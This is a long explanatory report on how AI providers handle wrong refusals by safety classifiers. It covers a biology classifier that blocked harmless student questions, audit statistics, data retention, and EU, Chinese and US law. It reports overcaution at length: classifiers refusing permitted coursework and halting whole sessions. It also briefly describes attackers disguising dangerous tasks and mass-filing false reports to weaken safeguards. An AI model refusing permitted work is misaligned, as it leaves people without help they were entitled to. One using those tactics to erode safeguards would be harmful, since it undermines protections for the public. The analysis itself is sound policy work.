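| The rules allow the request, but the classifier blocked it | The classifier team | The training examples or the threshold |
| The provider blocks such requests on purpose, as a safety margin | The classifier team and the policy owner | The classifier's accuracy, or the size of the margin |
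| The rules forbid the request, and the user objects to the rule | The policy owner | The rule, or who is exempt from it |
| An application developer's own filter blocked it | The application developer | The filter's settings |

If the settings were right and the rules allow coursework on how toxins cause disease, the report goes to the classifier team. The team should write many harmless questions like the one about cholera, along with harmful ones that resemble them, such as how to purify a toxin. An exception for the cholera question alone would fix very little, because it wouldn't cover the next student's question about diphtheria. After retraining the classifier on both kinds of question, the team can test it on questions they held back. If the new version allows the students' questions but also allows questions about purification, the team has to try again.

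Finally, the provider tells the student what it decided and whether the system now answers the question. People whose reports it rejects need a reply too. A user who learns that the block was correct under a particular rule can stop rewording the request and object to the rule instead.

### When the refusal has no clear label

Reports are much harder to sort if the refusal didn't identify its cause. In the June test, Claude Code displayed Fable 5's blocks as an "API Error" and said the request appeared to violate Anthropic's Usage Policy. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. "API Error" suggests a fault, and the mention of the policy suggests the user broke a rule, but the block came from a classifier with a very broad scope. Three users with the same problem might therefore report it in three ways, as a bug, a false positive and an unfair policy.

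A request ID lets the provider correct the user's guess about what caused a refusal. Without one, a reviewer has to search by account and time, or send the request again and hope for the same result. Resending may not reproduce the refusal if the classifier has changed or if the trigger was in a search result that the user never saw. When the model itself wrote the refusal, there is no classifier decision to look up.

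One complaint can also involve two problems: a wrong block, and software that stops working after any block. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. According to the June test, a single block can halt a whole job that several AI agents are working on together. The classifier team can fix the wrong block, but engineers also have to make the software continue after a block, even a correct one. If the provider files the complaint only under "false positive", the next block will stop the work again.

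### Anthropic's August 2026 biology update

Anthropic's update to Fable 5's biology safeguards was a large correction. Constantin says the excessive blocking had become a running joke by August. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, which it calls the classifier's constitution (a separate document from Claude's constitution), and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then prepared new training data based on the revised rules. Before releasing the retrained classifier, it checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content.

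Raising the blocking threshold would have been quicker, but it would have let through more of the content that scored near the old threshold, whether harmful or harmless. New rules and examples can teach the classifier to distinguish harmful content from harmless content.

It's not clear how much user reports contributed to the update, so it isn't good evidence that reporting a refusal gets a classifier changed. Anthropic had already said in its June launch post that it hoped to narrow all its classifiers as soon as possible, and it would probably have done this without complaints. Feedback may have helped it decide which harmless uses to describe, and it asked for more feedback in August.

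Anthropic has also described the 85% fall it measured in its tests in two different ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks across its products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says that classifiers fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The overall reduction could be much smaller under the second description. If 600 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch were elementary questions and 400 were research requests, cutting only the elementary ones by 85% would leave 90 of them and all 400 research requests, so total fallbacks would fall by 51%.

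A student can't learn from either version how often to expect a block. In the June test, Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions it was asked. If it was blocking nearly every such question, an 85% cut would leave about 15 blocks per 100 questions. A student who asked ten questions, each with an independent 15% chance of being blocked, would have an 80% chance of at least one block. Real blocks cluster by subject, so some students would see several and others none.

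Anthropic didn't publish the set of requests it tested, the share of the remaining blocks that are wrong, or the number of harmful requests that the new classifier misses. The number of misses matters most, because a provider could also cut fallbacks by 85% by weakening the classifier. A classifier that "generally" fires on harmful content could catch 99% of it or 80%. Anthropic gave more detail on cybersecurity in September, when it published the share of harmful test examples that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught and how often they blocked people looking for software vulnerabilities.

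Outsiders could partly check the biology claim by repeating the June test, which used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from a public set of exam questions. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. All the blocks were in high-school biology, college chemistry, college medicine and virology. The rate was 72% in those four subjects and 36% overall, so the overall rate depends heavily on the choice of subjects. A repeat should compare each subject separately, although 15 questions are too few to detect a small change. It also wouldn't measure how Fable 5 handles harmful requests.

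### Reports about the rule itself

The August update did not make Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, because Anthropic considers them dual-use. If a medicinal chemist reported such a block, the classifier had probably worked as intended.

Anthropic's example of the difficulty is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Live vaccines pose a similar problem, because making one means growing the pathogen it protects against. More training examples can't settle whether a chatbot should help with such work, because someone has to weigh the possible medicines against the possible weapons.

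A useful objection to a rule therefore needs different evidence from a report of an error. The policy owner would want to know what project the rule held up, whether the fallback model was good enough, and what effect the delay had. One detailed account from a vaccine laboratory could be more informative than a thousand thumbs-down clicks. A count of complaints is also one-sided, because users notice when a rule blocks their work but not when it prevents an attack. This is a good reason to bring in outside experts, as Anthropic did.

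Anthropic has kept the general rule but offered these researchers verified access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) confirms that both the rule and the verified access remain in place.

### Why the number of reports misleads

Most people who get a wrong refusal never report it, and some people report correct ones. In a hypothetical example, a classifier blocks 10,000 requests, 3,000 of them wrongly. If users report 5% of the wrong blocks and 1% of the correct ones, the provider gets 150 valid reports and 70 invalid ones. About 68% of the reports are valid, but 2,850 wrong blocks go unreported.

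A provider that took the 68% as its error rate would think that 6,800 of its blocks were wrong, more than twice the true number. If it counted only the valid reports, it would find 150 wrong blocks and miss the other 95%.

Changes in the number of reports can mislead too. Suppose the provider halves its errors and also makes the report button easier to find, so that everyone is twice as likely to use it:

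| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Correct blocks | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Valid reports | 150 | 150 |
| Mistaken reports | 70 | 140 |
| Total reports | 220 | 290 |
| Errors that nobody reports | 2,850 | 1,350 |

The classifier has improved a lot, but reports have gone up by about a third. A manager who looked only at the total number of reports might undo the improvement.

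A random audit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which users are angry enough to complain or can find the report button. If the provider picks 400 of the original 10,000 blocks at random and reviewers find that 120 are wrong, it can estimate an error rate of 30%, give or take 4.5 percentage points (a 95% margin), or about 2,550 to 3,450 wrong blocks in total.

The estimate depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they misjudge one in ten of both the correct and the wrong blocks, they will on average call 34% of blocks wrong when the true figure is 30%. Reviewing more blocks won't remove that bias, so it helps to have a second person judge some of them independently. The overall figure can also be useless for a single subject. If only 20 of the 400 blocks are about chemistry, the margin of error for chemistry is about 20 percentage points, and the provider would need a separate,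 larger sample of chemistry blocks.

Audits often miss rare faults. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 blocks happened because the name of a connected data source contained the word "disease". An audit of 400 would miss all ten about two times in three. One careful report like Famulare's, which traced a blocked "hello!" to the text sent along with it, could reveal the whole pattern. A provider therefore needs reports to discover problems and audits to measure how common they are. It also has to sample the requests it answered, because people who get help with something harmful are unlikely to report it.

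### Reports from people who want a weaker safeguard

Someone whose harmful request gets blocked can report the block as a mistake. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers already make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and they could do the same in a false report. Anthropic also says that people who copy its models by distillation often use thousands of fake accounts. Neither warning is about refusal reports, but an attacker with that many accounts could easily send false ones in bulk.

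If an attacker added 1,000 false reports to the 220 in the example, the valid share would drop from 68% to 12%. The false reports would waste reviewers' time, but they would do far more damage if the provider automatically labeled reported requests as harmless and trained the classifier on them. In that case, 1,070 of the 1,220 examples would teach the classifier to allow requests that it was right to block.

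A report of a wrong refusal should start a review, not count as a vote to change the classifier or policy. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends that organisations regularly build "adjudicated feedback" into their systems, which implies that somebody judges the feedback first. The provider can also group similar reports and review each group once, so that an attacker gains very little by sending the same complaint from 1,000 accounts.

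Honest reports can also weaken a safeguard. Each exception made in response may be sensible by itself, such as one for toxins in coursework and another for laboratory safety, but together they may let someone assemble a dangerous procedure from harmless-looking questions. To catch this, the provider has to test every new version against its full collection of harmful requests, including disguised ones, not just those closest to the latest change.

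### Keeping requests for review

Reviews and audits depend on stored requests. The 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 covers all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic through other companies' services. The company wanted the data mainly to detect new kinds of attack, but also to find and reduce false positives. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. It also promised to log each time a person viewed the data, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

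The retention rule covers much more than a provider needs to correct wrong blocks. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, so for that purpose alone Anthropic could have deleted most of the rest. It needs the other sessions to find attacks that its classifiers missed. Forrester points out that customers also have to consider government access. The rule arrived alongside a White House order that lets AI companies voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before release.

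Thirty days can also be too short. If Anthropic blocked a question on launch day, 9 June, it would have deleted that question about a month before it released the new classifier, unless an exception applied. Staff could still test the fix if they had written a similar question without the user's personal details. Removing those details is a good habit anyway, because a blocked biology question may well be about the user's own symptoms.

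Unlike people who report a refusal, people whose requests are picked for a random audit haven't chosen to have someone look at them. Using an AI reviewer can reduce this intrusion. To measure how often its classifiers block people who look for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled real traffic, had a language model grade it, and combined the results in a way meant to protect users' privacy. But the grader may make the same mistakes as the classifier, so people still need to review some of the requests.

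Anthropic is introducing a system for businesses called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers store the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. This could work well for a hospital, whose staff would recognise a question from the poisons unit. But the hospital would also prefer fewer blocks, and may not know Anthropic's rules well enough to judge a borderline case. When its reviewers found a wrong block, they could send Anthropic the case with the patient's details removed.

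### Checks from outside the provider

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework covers much of this process. In it, NIST asks organisations to let users report problems and appeal outcomes, and to use that feedback when evaluating their systems. NIST also asks them to plan for appeals and overrides after release, and to tell affected people about errors. None of this is specific to refusals. A provider might try to meet the first request by adding a thumbs-down button, even if nobody reads the feedback. NIST is revising the framework, so the details may change.

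The playbook that goes with the framework is more practical. NIST suggests measuring how well error reporting works, how many users take part, and how many know that they can. It also suggests tracking response times and comparing feedback with internal measures. The participation rate would be especially useful. If a provider knew that 5% of wrongly blocked users send a report, it could multiply its 150 valid reports by 20 to get the true figure of 3,000 errors. But it would first need an audit or a survey to learn that rate.

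The playbook also warns that people can game measurements. A team that gets a bonus for reducing reports, for example, could hide the button.

Oregon's state government has turned the framework into a simple test for its own use of AI. Under its *Attachment E User Feedback* (2026), the person responsible for a system should be able to promise that if someone flags a wrong or misleading answer, "a human will actually see it, and repeated issues will change the system". Having people read every report would be expensive for a chatbot with a billion users. But the provider could have people read a sample from each group of similar reports and still reasonably promise that repeated issues will change the system.

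Outside researchers can find problems that individual users miss. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 that third parties need better ways to report flaws in AI systems, and these would work well for wrong refusals. A researcher could submit something like the June test of Fable 5, which records the model, the software version, the source of the questions, the exact error and the results from a second model. An engineer could learn more from this than from 43 separate complaints. But an outsider can't tell which blocks the provider intended, so the provider would still have to sort them.

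Providers already pay outsiders to find ways past their safeguards. Testers spent over 1,000 hours on this in a bug bounty that Anthropic ran before launching Fable 5. The launch post doesn't mention a similar reward for reporting wrong blocks. A provider could offer one for each new *pattern* of wrong blocks, if the report includes several harmless examples that anyone can repeat. Paying for each wrong block would lead people to send in hundreds of versions of the same question, such as the giraffe question.

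Published error rates would let users judge a classifier without running their own tests, but they need some context. Before launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of tasks, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, while Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right. A task is not the same as a session, and most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis saw were on science questions, which ordinary users may ask less often. A useful publication would give separate figures for each subject, as in this invented example:

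> In October, version 14 of our biology classifier blocked 10,000 requests. Reviewers checked a random sample of 400 and judged that our published rules allowed 120 of them (30%, plus or minus 4.5 points). We count blocks in our safety margin as wrong. Version 14 caught 98% of the harmful requests in our test set, compared with 97% for version 13.

When a provider reports both kinds of error together, readers can see whether it reduced wrong blocks by letting more harmful requests through. They still have to trust the provider's choice of which blocks to review and its reviewers' judgment. An independent auditor could draw the sample and check some of the decisions. The auditor would have to read people's blocked requests, so should face the same limits on access and storage as the provider's staff.

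## What does the law require?

A provider that published the error rates in that example would mostly be doing so voluntarily. In the European Union, the law requires large social networks to explain removals, hear complaints and report how accurate their automated moderation is. Legislators wrote these duties for users' posts, and it's far from clear how many of them apply when a chatbot declines to answer.

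### The EU's rules for online services

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, covers "intermediary services", which carry, store or search for other people's information. It applies to any company that offers such a service in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. In the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), the duties grow with the kind of service:

| Kind of service | Example in a chatbot product | What the provider owes |
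|---|---|---|
| Any intermediary service | ChatGPT's search feature | Terms that set out its restrictions and moderation tools (Article 14); yearly figures on moderation, including complaints, reversals and the possible error rate of automated tools (Article 15) |
| Hosting service, which stores information for users | Possibly saved conversations and uploaded files | Also a statement of reasons for certain restrictions (Article 17) |
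| Online platform, which also shows that information to the public | A store of user-made chatbots, or a public forum | Also a complaints system (Article 20) and access to an outside body (Article 21) |

Small companies are generally exempt from the yearly figures and from Articles 20 and 21.

A statement of reasons has to give the facts behind the decision, identify the law or contract term that the content broke, and explain why the content broke it. It also has to disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to challenge the decision. A notice like ChatGPT's "This content can't be shown" would fall well short of these requirements.

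Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must reverse a wrong decision promptly and give reasons for its answer. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform can't leave this to software alone. A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to a certified independent body of their choice under Article 21. That body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and charges the user little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees. But the body's decision isn't binding, so if the platform refuses to carry it out, the user would have to go to court.

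### Does the DSA cover a refused prompt?

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act probably does not require providers to explain an AI refusal, although the wording leaves room for argument. It applies only if the service is a hosting service, the restriction is one of the types the article lists, and the provider imposed it because the user's information was illegal or broke the provider's terms.

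A chatbot that saves conversations stores information for its users, so part of it may well be a hosting service. But when the chatbot refuses a request, the user is denied an answer, and writing an answer is not storage.

The list of restrictions also fits refusals poorly. It includes removing or hiding information that the user provided, but users can usually still see their question after a refusal. It also includes suspending the service "in whole or in part". A lawyer could argue that a blocked message is a small partial suspension. The category can stretch, since OpenAI counted even warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Still, "suspension" more naturally means losing a service for some time than failing to get one answer from a chatbot that will take the next question.

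If a court did treat a blocked prompt as a partial suspension, the requirement about the provider's grounds would have an odd effect. Someone refused help with ransomware could demand a statement of reasons, because the provider had decided that the request broke its terms. A programmer blocked by Anthropic's safety margin would have a weaker claim, because Anthropic doesn't assume that such requests break its rules. So would a user blocked by a malfunction, which involves no judgment about the content. The claim would also be weaker when a classifier stops the chatbot's answer, because the offending text didn't come from the user.

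The companies' reports suggest that they don't treat refusals as decisions under the Act. In its report for 2024, OpenAI listed closing accounts, disabling links to shared conversations, blocking search results and removing forum posts among the actions it might take against content, but it didn't list refusing prompts.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), its first, covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that Anthropic considers within the Act's scope. The overview lists prompt classifiers among "safety-by-design" protections that also apply outside that scope, and separates these from the content moderation that the figures cover. Anthropic also says the EU's reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. This is fair, since the EU designed the categories around notices about content and the removal of posts.

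These reports show only how the companies read the Act, and a court might read it differently. If a court did apply Article 17 to every refusal, providers would have to send so many statements that they would certainly automate them. Automation might make the wording more generic, although each statement could at least name the filter that caused the refusal.

Article 14 may be more useful for now. It requires an intermediary service to describe its restrictions in plain language and to apply them diligently and proportionately, with regard for users' freedom of expression. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* state that the company may restrict content, limit features or suspend accounts, and refer readers to another page for details. Such terms describe possible restrictions but don't identify what stopped a particular message.

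### Banned accounts and shared chatbots

A banned user has a much better claim, because Article 17 lists account suspension and termination. If the chatbot counts as a hosting service and the ban was over something the user typed or uploaded, the provider has to explain it. The recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after pasting in CVs got little more than that label. If Article 17 applied, OpenAI would have had to explain which facts it relied on and why they amounted to a breach of its terms, and the recruiter could have responded.

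On its general moderation page, OpenAI tells users that it "may notify" them of its reasons. Where Article 17 applies, OpenAI must notify them, as long as it knows how to contact them and the content isn't deceptive bulk advertising.

The right to complain is less certain. Article 20 covers online platforms, which distribute content to the public, and a private conversation isn't public. OpenAI confirms in its cover letter that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under that article, but it is unclear whether these include bans over private messages. OpenAI generally hears appeals against bans anyway. The recruiter had doubted that a human reviews them, but OpenAI stated in its 2024 report that a human agent does.

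Custom GPTs fit the Act much better. A user writes the instructions, and OpenAI stores them and offers the result to the public through its store. If OpenAI removes a custom GPT over its content, the creator can expect reasons, a complaints system and access to an outside body. This may be one reason OpenAI takes appeals about custom GPTs but not about refused messages.

Outsiders can also check online platforms more easily than other hosting services. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, all hosting services must give their users statements of reasons, but only online platforms have to send copies to a public database. Researchers would therefore find no record there of a ban from a service that only hosts private chats.

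Article 12 of the DSA also requires every intermediary service to give users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, which could help someone who doesn't know where to complain. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* names an AI chat interface as the company's single point of contact for EU users and adds an American toll-free telephone number. Whether this is enough depends on whether users can reach a person through either one.

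### What changes now that ChatGPT is a "very large" search engine?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold for the tier is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million in the six months to the end of September.

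The designation is based on that search feature. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web as well as respond to prompts, according to a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Vermeulen and Lemoine note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two functions. They compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which covered its social network but not its messaging. They say it is unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated in its own right.

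Even a broad reading would not give a refused user an appeal, because Articles 20 and 21 depend on whether a service is an online platform, not on how large its search engine is. If ChatGPT search leaves out a website, the user may never know. The website's owner has probably not asked OpenAI to store anything, so Article 17 is hard to apply to the owner as well.

The new duties concern patterns of refusals rather than individual ones. OpenAI must assess whether the design of its service creates systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A user could report a single refusal with the thumbs-down button. But if ChatGPT search regularly refused questions about a war while answering similar questions about other subjects, that pattern could restrict access to information for millions of people and would belong in the risk assessment.

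Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that this assessment could include the chat function as a "related system", even if only search is covered directly. They also point out that approved researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks. A team could ask for figures on refusals by subject and language, which would be far better evidence than a collection of complaints. Annual independent audits would be another check, although an auditor might not look at refusals unless OpenAI or the Commission treated them as a risk.

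OpenAI will also have to provide a short summary of its terms, including the available remedies, and publish the terms in the official languages of every EU country where it offers the service. These requirements should make it easier for users to find out that there is no appeal.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company makes such a decision on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

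A classifier's refusal is automated, so it meets the first condition, but losing one answer is rarely significant enough to meet the second. The student with the cholera question can find the answer in a textbook. A freelancer who loses an account containing months of client work has a more serious claim. But if a person properly reviewed that ban before it took effect, the decision wasn't solely automated. According to OpenAI's 2024 report, findings of violations that can lead to termination typically result from manual review, which would put many of its bans outside Article 22.

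The GDPR's right of access may be more practical. People can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and a safety flag attached to a named account is arguably personal data. The company normally has a month to reply. Its reply could reveal a flag the user was never told about, but a provider that deletes blocked requests after 30 days might have nothing left by then. Providers might also withhold details that would expose how their classifiers work. The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, which could help an adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a child.

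Article 22 may change, because the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between EU governments did not include this change. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in July 2026, when separate amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

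### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act has a right that sounds ideal for refused users, a "right to explanation of individual decision-making". The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current text, which has much narrower conditions than the title suggests:

- A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, has made a decision based on the system's output.
- The system is a high-risk one from the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. (Critical infrastructure is in the annex, but Article 86 excludes it.)
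- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Someone who meets these conditions can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A university that used AI to rank applicants would probably have to explain a rejection to the applicant, but it would not have to explain to a student why a general-purpose chatbot refused to discuss cholera. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right can apply even if a person made the final decision, but it doesn't include an appeal.

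It's also unclear when the right became usable. Article 86 kept the general start date of 2 August 2026, because the July amendments postponed only parts of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But under *Article 113* of the amended Act, the rules in Chapter III that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A rejected applicant could argue that the annex already lists the system, but the university could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The university's argument seems stronger, since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, not every system used in a listed area.

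The same amendments gave providers a new reason to refuse requests. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose image generator can fall under the ban if it foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters as safeguards.

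The law's recitals, which explain its purpose, also make clear that medical simulations and clothing try-on apps can remain lawful. A cautious provider might still block some of these uses, much as Anthropic blocked harmless biology requests. The suggested safeguards include a way to report prohibited material, but not a way for users such as radiographers to report wrongly blocked images. A provider therefore has a clearer legal incentive to catch abuse than to correct false positives.

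### China limits refusals in testing

China imposes a broader duty to hear complaints. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Article 15 requires them to set up convenient complaint channels, publish how they handle complaints and how long this takes, and report the result. The article doesn't limit complaints to harmful answers, so a complaint about a wrong refusal seems to be covered. But the article doesn't give users a right to know which rule or filter caused the refusal, or to get a fresh decision from a person.

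China also has a technical standard that sets a numerical limit on over-refusal. The standard was first published as TC260-003 in 2024 and followed by a national standard in 2025. It calls for two banks of at least 500 test questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of harmless questions it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. A model that refused 15 out of 300 harmless questions would still meet the limit.

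Setting both limits prevents a company from passing by refusing everything or by answering everything. But the harmless questions cover subjects like Chinese culture, history and geography, so a model that refused every question about toxins might still pass. The test also depends on which questions the authorities want refused, including political ones, so a low over-refusal rate on this test doesn't mean the model discusses politics freely.

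### The United States relies on narrower rules

US federal law gives chatbot users no general right to a reason for a refusal or to an appeal. NIST's framework is voluntary, and the government has more influence as a customer. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells federal agencies what to require when they buy large language models. Under the memorandum, contracts should include a way for users to report answers that violate two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

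A federal historian could presumably use this channel if a model refused a factual question for ideological reasons. A colleague blocked by an overcautious cybersecurity filter would have a weaker case, because the filter might be wrong without being biased. Neither gains a right to a new decision, and the memorandum does not help members of the public who use the same model at home.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell people they are talking to an AI when they might otherwise think it was human, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. That protocol may lead to more refusals, but the law doesn't require operators to explain them.

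California's privacy regulations on automated decisions are closer to Article 22 of the GDPR. They require notices and, in some cases, an opt-out or a human appeal. Businesses already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare, which would include an automated rejection of a tenant but not an ordinary chatbot refusal.

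### When the user gets a worse answer

It is less clear how these laws apply to fallbacks and hidden degradation, because the user still gets an answer. No EU or US rule described here clearly requires an application to name the model that wrote the answer. The AI Act's transparency rules require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but a user who chose Fable 5 and got Opus 4.8 already knows they are dealing with one.

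Article 14 of the DSA comes closest to banning secret restrictions, since it requires a service to describe its restrictions and moderation tools in its terms. Anthropic described Fable 5's hidden safeguard in a system card, which is separate from its terms. But the article applies only to intermediary services, and probably not to a developer who calls the model through an API. A general warning in the terms might be enough to comply, even if users never learned which answers were affected.

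Consumer law may offer more protection. EU law forbids businesses to mislead consumers by leaving out important information, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices. A customer could argue that a company advertised one level of performance and secretly supplied another. Anthropic could point to the system card, though that seems a weak answer to someone who had read only the launch post. But many of those affected were professional AI developers, and EU consumer law generally doesn't protect people who buy for work.

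| What happened | European Union | China | United States | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Reasons, if a hosting service imposed it over content; complaint and outside review if it is an online platform; human intervention for some fully automated decisions | Complaint channel | No general federal right | Whether private chats give users the full DSA complaint rights |
| Refused message | Probably no individual right under the DSA; rarely significant enough for the GDPR or AI Act | Complaint channel; 5% limit in testing | Feedback channel in some federal contracts | No clear right to the cause or a fresh decision |
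| Fallback | Possible consumer claim if the seller misdescribed the service | Complaint channel | Possible deception claim | No clear duty to name the model that answered |
| Hidden degradation | Restrictions must be in the terms of services under the DSA; possible consumer claim | Complaint channel, if the user notices | Possible deception claim | No clear duty to tell the user when it happens |
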